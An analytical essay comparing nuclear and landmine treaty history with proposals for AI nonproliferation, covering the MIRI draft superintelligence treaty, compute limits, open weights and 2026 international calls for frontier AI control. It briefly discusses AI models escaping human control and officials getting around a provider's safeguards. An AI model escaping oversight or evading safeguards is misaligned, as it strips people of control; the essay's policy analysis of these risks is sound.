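In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. UN News (2025) reports that they argued Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their security situation. The three Baltic states had given notice by the start of July, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, and all five had left by early 2026. Ukraine, which cannot leave during a war, claims instead to have "suspended" its obligations, a step Landmine Monitor considers unlawful.

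The five departures, out of 166 members, matter more because all five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus. They had given up a weapon that Russia kept and was using nearby, and the treaty could offer them nothing in return for their restraint because Russia had never joined. Danger alone does not explain their decision, since Norway also borders Russia and decided in 2025 to stay. Even so, the withdrawals show that when a treaty goes ahead without the main holders of a weapon, members may keep the rule for ten or twenty years and then drop it when they start to think they need the weapon.

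### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

The next campaign applied the same method to nuclear weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and others proposed negotiations on a ban, and in December 2016 the General Assembly voted to hold them. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs says Ireland was one of the states that "lobbied for and negotiated" the treaty. The conference adopted the text on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

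Members may not make, possess, test, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear state that joins must take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them by an agreed deadline. Members also may not let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory. A similar clause had kept Ireland from co-sponsoring Sweden's resolution in 1961, but by 2017 Ireland was ready to accept one.

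The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021. By late 2025, 99 states had signed or joined it, and 74 of those were full members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. Most of the members had already promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining required them to give up little.

The United States, Britain and France stayed away from the conference and declared on the day it ended that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They argued that a ban which ignored the reasons for nuclear deterrence would not eliminate a single weapon. NATO governments also say the treaty could weaken the NPT. Ireland disagrees. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's profile of Ireland, it told a meeting of NPT members in July 2024 that the new treaty was "fully consistent and complementary with the NPT" and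 helped to carry out Article VI, the duty to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty's supporters expect it to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons disreputable, and point to banks and pension funds that no longer invest in the companies that make them.

So far no state has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty, as its opponents predicted, and in October 2024 Ireland itself complained to the First Committee of "increasing reliance on nuclear weapons in security doctrines". The claim about stigma is harder to test, because nobody has a good way to measure whether governments are slightly more reluctant to threaten nuclear use than they would have been without the treaty.

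In 2024 Ireland returned to a smaller request, much like the study commission Aiken asked for in 1958. It proposed a UN panel on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, the first such UN study since 1989. The Assembly approved it with 136 votes in favour. Britain, France and Russia voted against it, although it would not require them to give up any weapons.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. Austria tried to speed up the discussions by taking the issue to the General Assembly, where, like Ireland, it introduced a new resolution each autumn.

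| Year | Main request | First Committee vote | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The UN secretary-general should collect governments' views | 164–5–8 | For |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | For |
| 2025 | The CCW should finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | Against |
| 2026 | The CCW should move on to negotiations | 163–5–9 | Against |

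The full Assembly confirmed the first three resolutions, the 2025 one by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Introducing that resolution, Austria said its priority was a legal framework "with clear red lines". Russia voted against all four resolutions. China abstained on the first (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023). Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in a newsletter and favours a treaty, reports that the no votes in October 2026 came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

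The votes overstate the support for a treaty. An "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines, which is what the United States and Russia wanted. During the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but only about a dozen backed a one-year deadline. Some of the governments that supported Ireland in 1959 were likewise voting only for a study.

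#### The proposal of October 2026

In September 2026 a CCW expert group chaired by the Netherlands reached a first agreement, a text defining lethal autonomous weapons that 128 countries accepted, according to New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). American and Russian delegates had weakened the text, but the sponsors could still build on it. Later that month Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, told a meeting in New York that states "should not waste that progress". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty and co-sponsored the meeting, says in *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) that more than 70 states had said they were willing to start negotiating in November.

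Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed a timetable. An expert group open to all would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven did not list any weapons to ban and asked only for a decision to negotiate, based on the elements agreed in September. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 30 days of talks over two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

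#### The Geneva conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported Schialer's version early in the week. But by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which meant governments had not agreed on them, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

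The majority made concessions through Friday night. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and at about two in the morning the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. Other delegates had heard that the Russians had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the text no longer included "negotiate" or the reference to prohibitions, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

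The expert group will work on this in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

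The Swiss description is generous. The group has made some progress, since its last task was to draft elements of an instrument and it can now draft the instrument itself. But the United States and Russia can each still prevent the instrument from becoming law, and no army has to change anything in the meantime. Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will have to seek it elsewhere. Canada did this with mines in 1996, after the CCW disappointed it, and got a strong treaty without the three largest military powers.

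### Asking holders to keep or to give up

The Irish resolutions let the nuclear states keep their weapons, while the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 nuclear treaty require members to destroy any banned weapons they hold. A protocol with real prohibitions on autonomous weapons would stop armies from using systems they are developing or have already deployed in combat. This difference probably explains much of why the superpowers accepted Ireland's proposal but the United States and Russia have rejected or resisted the later ones.

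Ireland's request did require a concession from the nuclear powers, since the United States eventually gave up the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet. But the fleet was only an option that the United States did not yet rely on, and the United States benefited in return, because a rule against the spread of nuclear weapons protects the states that already have them from new rivals. A ban that applies equally to all states takes away that advantage, so the sponsors of the later treaties were asking for more and had less to offer in return.

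Ireland's record supports this explanation. Ireland promoted both nuclear treaties, and its reputation as a serious sponsor was presumably no worse in 2017 than in 1961. The four nuclear powers let its resolution pass in 1961, but none of today's nine will join the treaty it promoted in 2017. American policy on mines also supports the explanation. In 1992 the United States stopped exporting mines but kept its own, which is close to what Aiken asked of the nuclear powers. It later refused to sign a treaty that would have required it to give up its stock.

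The votes on autonomous weapons are weaker evidence. The United States supported the early resolutions, which asked for reports and talks, and opposed the later ones, which pointed towards negotiations. But Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in between, which may explain the change of vote better than the resolutions' wording does.

Holders sometimes oppose texts that would not require them to give up anything, which is evidence against a simple version of the explanation. In Geneva, Russia refused the word "negotiate", although the holders would have given up nothing by agreeing to it. Britain, France and Russia opposed even a study of nuclear war. Holders also consider what a modest text may lead to, as American officials did in 1958 and 1960. Aiken could honestly tell them that his proposal led to a rule they could accept, but Austria cannot tell Russia the same about autonomous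 weapons.

Three cases cannot settle the question. All three asked holders to give something up, so Ireland's is still the only example of the milder request. The later cases also differed from Ireland's in other ways. Their campaigns relied heavily on private groups and on appeals about civilian suffering, whereas Aiken appealed to the great powers' own safety. The CCW's consensus rule gave the United States and Russia a veto that no state had in the Assembly. In the 1960s, both superpowers feared particular new nuclear states, a motive with no obvious counterpart in the later campaigns. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions fits the pattern, since the United States, Russia and China also refused to join it. But it hardly counts as independent evidence, because MAG, a mine-clearance charity, describes it as inspired by the Mine Ban Treaty.

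Some states do give up weapons they hold. Britain and France destroyed their mines, and the United States and Russia accepted a treaty in 1993 that required them to destroy their chemical weapons. The decision seems to depend on how much a government thinks it needs the weapon. Finland and Poland were willing to do without mines until they felt threatened by Russia, and then they left the mine ban treaty.

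The most encouraging case for a small sponsor is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which the CCW's members adopted by consensus in 1995 after years of pressure from Sweden and the Red Cross. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined. Sweden had raised the subject in the 1980s, and by the time the ban was adopted, armies had developed such lasers but did not yet depend on them. By contrast, when Austria, Ireland and five other states proposed treaty talks on autonomous weapons in October 2026, both sides in Ukraine were already fighting with increasingly autonomous drones.

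## What an AI nonproliferation rule would have to forbid

In debates about AI, "nonproliferation" can mean either keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond those who already have it or stopping anyone, including the leading countries, from building it. Ireland asked for the first with nuclear weapons and left disarmament, which corresponds to the second, for later.

The two aims address different dangers. Keeping a powerful AI model in few hands makes it harder for terrorists or hostile governments to misuse it. It does much less to stop the model itself from escaping human control, which could happen even in the best-guarded laboratory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risks of four possible futures. In one, the US government races to build the most advanced AI and tries to control its development everywhere else. The paper rates the risk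 of misuse in that future as low, but the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. Only a coordinated worldwide halt gets a low rating on all three. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants such a halt, so other people might rate the futures differently, but the distinction between misuse and loss of control doesn't depend on the ratings.

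Most plans modelled on the NPT pursue the first aim, usually by controlling computer chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time). This is looser than the Irish bargain, because any state could qualify by regulating its companies.

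*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes several more plans, none of which requires the leading countries to stop developing advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors while strengthening its own position. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have a group of states regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and withhold essential inputs from nonmembers. A plan called "NPT+" would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on how states may use it.

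### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that combines the two aims (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They want to prevent AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe, and think this could take decades. Each member would promise not to build such a system or let anyone on its territory work towards one.

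Nobody can reliably predict how capable a new model will be, so the draft limits the computation used to train it. That computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must report it in advance and use only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors must both agree |
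| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 mentions an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted maximum. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

The chip rules help enforce the training limits. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the banned level, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because such research could let developers get the same results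 from fewer chips.

Scher and colleagues use "nonproliferation" mainly to mean measures against countries outside the agreement. Members would deny these countries AI chips and the machines for making them, and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could attack a facility that was developing superintelligence. A member would have to give a year's notice before leaving, and the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The NPT requires three months' notice and gives the remaining members no such power.

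The draft would require more of the leading countries than Ireland's proposal did because it rests on a different view of the danger. Aiken could leave the bomb with its existing owners because he thought they would deter each other. The MIRI researchers think superintelligence would be catastrophic whoever built it, so no state could safely have it. The ban would therefore apply equally to every state, but the United States and China would have more power to run it. They would be the first and perhaps the only members of the governing council, each with a veto. Seán MacEntee's complaint that the Irish proposal divided states into two classes would apply to the draft too.

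Small states would also have no part in starting the agreement. MIRI imagines the United States and China beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then move to information-sharing and then to verified limits, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt today. The record of the landmine and nuclear-ban treaties suggests that even somewhat worried governments would be hard to persuade to give something up.

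### What could spread

A nuclear weapon is an object that someone has to build or hand over, whereas an AI capability can spread in at least five ways, some much easier to detect than others.

A model's **weights** are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Some companies publish them, including the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models compete with the closed ones of OpenAI and Anthropic (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

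*Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking skills. Epoch AI also reports that the gap across all skills has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions are not publicly available. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

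Publication of a model is easy to see because the company announces it, but afterwards nobody can tell who is running a copy. Theft is harder to notice because the owner still has the original. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company yet had the security needed to stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee.

**Chips** are physical, expensive and made by very few firms. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors cannot detect them as they would uranium, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Governments also do not always want to limit the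 trade. According to the think tank NIPP, the United States dropped a broad rule on AI exports in May 2025, two days before it was to take effect, because officials thought it would stifle American innovation.

**Training methods.** Better methods spread through papers, shared code and conversation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of about seven. Outsiders may detect a secret method only when a rival's model suddenly improves. Secrecy also has a poor record. A study by Toby Ord, reviewed by Hatz, describes how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb.

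**People.** Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Outsiders can often see that a researcher has changed employer, but not what knowledge the researcher took to the new job. The MIRI draft relies on interviews and whistleblower protection. It also cites a programme that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

**Remote access.** Most people use the leading models over the internet, without holding the weights. The provider can see what its customers ask for, but other governments generally cannot. In June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic said the order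 covered all foreign nationals and did not explain the security concern in detail (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026). The company complied by taking both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). No government could have withdrawn published weights in this way. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

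### The Irish Resolution rewritten for AI

The version below adapts the Irish Resolution's two undertakings to AI and keeps as much of their wording as possible. It is our illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> 1. States that have a listed model under their jurisdiction undertake not to relinquish control of it, or transmit the information necessary for its manufacture, to states or persons without one, and to hold their companies to the same rule.
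> 2. States that have no listed model undertake not to manufacture or otherwise acquire control of one, and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so.

A "listed model" is one that has shown a specified dangerous capability in an agreed test, for example by breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. "Control" means the power to run the model on hardware of one's choice and to change its safeguards.

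#### A company publishes open weights

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as by far the largest open-weight model up to then. If Kimi K3 had been on the list, publishing its weights would have broken the first undertaking, because it gave everyone control of the model at once. Other states would have broken the second as soon as someone on their territory downloaded the model and could run it. Since nobody can recall published weights, governments would have to test models before release and be able to block it.

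DeepSeek has adopted roughly this kind of rule for itself. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. It can release a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight one. A model that matches or beats it needs further analysis and approval. At the highest tier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below its red lines. It tests models without the protections of its online service, because people who download the weights can run them without those protections.

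DeepSeek sets the red lines and judges its own models, so this is much weaker than a treaty. But it shows that a company committed to open weights can accept limits on them. It also makes sense to compare new models with what is already public, because banning the release of a capability that anyone can already download would achieve little.

#### A model rented through the cloud

The redraft allows a company to run a listed model on its own machines and sell access to foreigners, because the company keeps control of the model. The word "control" also allowed the United States to keep warheads in West Germany. But a West German pilot could not use an American warhead until the US president released it, whereas a paying customer can use a model immediately. Only the provider's safeguards keep the customer from the model's dangerous capabilities, and the American order of June 2026 suggests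 that governments do not always trust those safeguards.

Drafters could extend the rule to cover use as well as control, but then countries without a listed model could not use one even for harmless purposes. Drafters would probably find more support for requiring only that providers know who their customers are and keep safeguards that pass an agreed test.

#### A capability copied from a rival's outputs

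Developers can train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation, which the redraft handles badly. If answers count as "information necessary for its manufacture", every company that sells access to a listed model is in breach, but if they don't, a rival can buy much of what it needs. The second undertaking forbids a state without a listed model to make one by any method, but distillation can be hard to detect because collecting answers for training can look like ordinary heavy use. If the company copying a model and the company that developed it are both in holder states, such as the United States and China, the copying breaks neither undertaking.

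Governments have not settled how their rules should treat models trained on another model's outputs. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, write that it is unclear how the order affects models that other companies trained on DeepSeek's outputs, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models.

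#### A foreign data centre run by a US firm

An American firm that runs its own listed model in a data centre abroad keeps control of it, and the redraft permits this as long as the host government cannot seize the machines or copy the weights. The case is harder when the firm rents its chips to a local company that uses them to train a listed model. The firm has handed over no model or information, so the United States has kept its promise, and only the host state is in breach. The Irish Resolution left a similar gap for reactors and nuclear material.

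Closing the gap would require a rule on computing power. Belfield describes a Biden-era US requirement that companies with data centres report large computing jobs they ran there for foreign customers. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Belfield also suggests sending regular, anonymised usage reports to auditors, who could look for unreported training runs without seeing what customers were computing.

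### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments own all the world's nuclear weapons, but companies own the leading AI models. Governments could still enforce a nonproliferation rule by giving those companies orders. Scher and colleagues note that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its private industry comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The order to Anthropic took effect within days. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though Brand and Lambert report that approval would be automatic for open-source technologies. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow if it wanted to.

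Aiken argued that holders lose power by giving their weapons away. This argument is weaker for AI models owned by companies. A company earns money by giving more people access to its model, and may win customers from a rival by publishing the weights. A rule against the spread of AI would therefore go against the holders' commercial interests, which the nuclear rule mostly did not.

AI is also useful almost everywhere. The AI Frontiers article contrasts it with nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters most for weapons. It argues that export controls on such a useful technology encourage others to develop substitutes, so the controls delay its spread but cannot prevent it. The usual reply is to restrict only the most dangerous systems. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style rules may suit AI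 that could do broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. A narrower rule would still restrict some useful AI, because the same model often has both harmful and beneficial uses. For example, a model that can turn a security fix into an attack can probably also help programmers write the fix.

A more serious difficulty is that training a model to a given capability takes less compute each year. If the requirement keeps dropping to a third each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, would take less than the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² in a little over four years. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Nuclear planners had a milder version of this worry. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk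 quotes a forecast by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might come down "by a factor of two to five times". But making a bomb still required enriched uranium or plutonium.

Scher and colleagues address this in two ways: their treaty organisation could lower the thresholds, and their research restrictions would slow the improvements that reduce the computing power needed for training. If the restrictions failed, the thresholds would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary computers, which the researchers consider wrong and perhaps impossible. A much less ambitious rule than the NPT, meant only to delay the spread of each capability by a year or two, would avoid this problem and might still give defenders time to prepare.

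Finally, AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test to show that someone new has acquired the capability. The NPT could define a nuclear state as one that had tested a weapon before a set date. The AI Frontiers article argues that having even an old bomb changes a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. One reply is that nuclear tests were never a complete guide either, since South Africa built bombs without testing them. Another is that a rule could rely on monitoring training instead. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier models. This is plausible for known companies with large data centres, but much less so for a model that someone has copied or trained on scattered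 machines.

### What researchers make of the analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early attempts to control the atom, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She finds that many writers reject copying the International Atomic Energy Agency directly, because software is harder to inspect than nuclear material and governments agree less about the risk of AI than they did about the risk of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic about verification. He thinks the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments prepare early and focus on chips.

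She mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows them what has failed before and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but her choice of sources favours it, since she included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case. The AI Frontiers article, which is outside that group, says that nuclear-style institutions draw effort away from better models, such as the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

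Eoin McNamara, a researcher at a Finnish institute, takes a middle position in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024). He thinks a treaty could attach a stigma to particularly dangerous uses of AI, as the NPT did to new nuclear programmes. But stigma was only one of several barriers to building a bomb, and AI is much easier to copy. He would add licensing and chip tracking.

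The most important historical claim in Hatz's review is the argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a balance could come from each power deterring the other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contends that AI as capable as humans would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, but could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. If Fearon is right, the United States and China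 already have the vulnerability that Boudreaux considers necessary, and would also face a common threat from others. Aiken made a similar argument in 1958.

Boudreaux's claim about mutual vulnerability fits the treaty better than the Irish Resolution. In 1961, when both superpowers let the resolution pass, the United States still had a large lead in long-range missiles. By 1968, when they signed the treaty, the Soviet Union had closed much of the gap. Mutual vulnerability may therefore have been necessary for a binding agreement but not for the earlier resolution.

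## What small and middle states have proposed on frontier AI

Small and middle states made several proposals on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, most of them in the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. The closest to Ireland's campaign was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by national leaders that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September. The leaders want AI to stay under human control, but they don't ask anyone not to pass on or acquire dangerous models.

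### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Warnings from inside the AI companies led to the Call. In early September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of development. By mid-month Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was discussing the subject with other leaders. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

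He recruited some of the signatories by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Ireland's soundings in 1961 had taken more than three months. The statement had to be fairly general for so many leaders to join so quickly.

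It makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

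A weakness of the first request is that companies cannot make testing mandatory for their rivals. Only governments can do that, and most frontier developers are under US or Chinese jurisdiction. The signatories also did not promise to legislate at home. Sharing incident reports is more practical, because governments could start without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

The third request comes closest to proposing a treaty, but its verb is only "explore". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the Call as asking for binding government oversight, which is stronger than the Call's wording. The nonbinding Irish Resolution of 1961 went further than "explore", asking states to use their "best endeavours" to conclude an agreement.

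#### Who signed

The Call launched with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Finland's president and prime minister and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The others came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

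Other counts were higher. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave 21 countries the next day, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, gave 22. Both probably counted Finland twice, then either left out the Commission or treated it as a country. The Call stayed open to other leaders, so a late signature could also explain the higher numbers.

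Of the four small states with strong AI talent, Canada and Singapore signed at launch and Israel and Switzerland did not. Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either. Not signing didn't always mean opposition. That week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

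Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for coordination but thought practical measures were necessary. He wanted every country to license AI developers, hold them liable for harm, ban the most dangerous lines of development, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A government could adopt most of these measures without waiting for the United States or China, though a country that excluded a leading model would lose access to it.

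Norway has at least committed to following up the Call when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, and has made the safety of the most advanced models its top priority as chair, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

### Singapore's framework convention

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider every option, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The headline on Garekar's report calls this a proposal, which is a little too strong because Balakrishnan offered no text and did not ask the Assembly to decide anything. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework in his speech.

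A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most of the hard obligations for later. The usual model is the UN climate convention of 1992. Its members agreed on emission targets for rich countries only in 1997, in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. Aiken worked in the opposite order, starting with one narrow obligation, and was content to leave the institutions and larger aims for later. A framework is easier to join, but a government can belong to it for years without having to restrain itself.

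Balakrishnan named three sources of risk: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by rogue actors to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. A rule against the spread of dangerous models would mainly help with misuse. He also wanted an institution that could do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their fields, and he insisted that states without the most advanced models should have a meaningful stake in it.

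Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies with frontier models stood to make. Aiken had reasoned in much the same way about nuclear disarmament in 1958. But Aiken also asked the great powers to take a specific step in the meantime, and Balakrishnan made no such request in his speech.

### Canada's ideas and the Paris declaration

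Carney has suggested a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and whose standards national regulators apply voluntarily. Some Canadian lawmakers go further and are campaigning for an international treaty on superintelligence, though their campaign does not commit the government.

The next joint text came from Paris on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it along with ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn. Five of the six governments had signed the September Call, which the declaration mentions as part of its groundwork.

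The signatories agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as well as loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format so that outsiders can compare them. The companies' commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" is worded more strongly, but it refers to standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For an American company these are presumably American authorities, so the US government would decide how strict the standards are.

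Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was weak, which seems right. The signatures are still useful, because a rule on AI would have to apply to these companies, and two of the leading ones have now publicly accepted outside evaluation. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not on the list of signatories.

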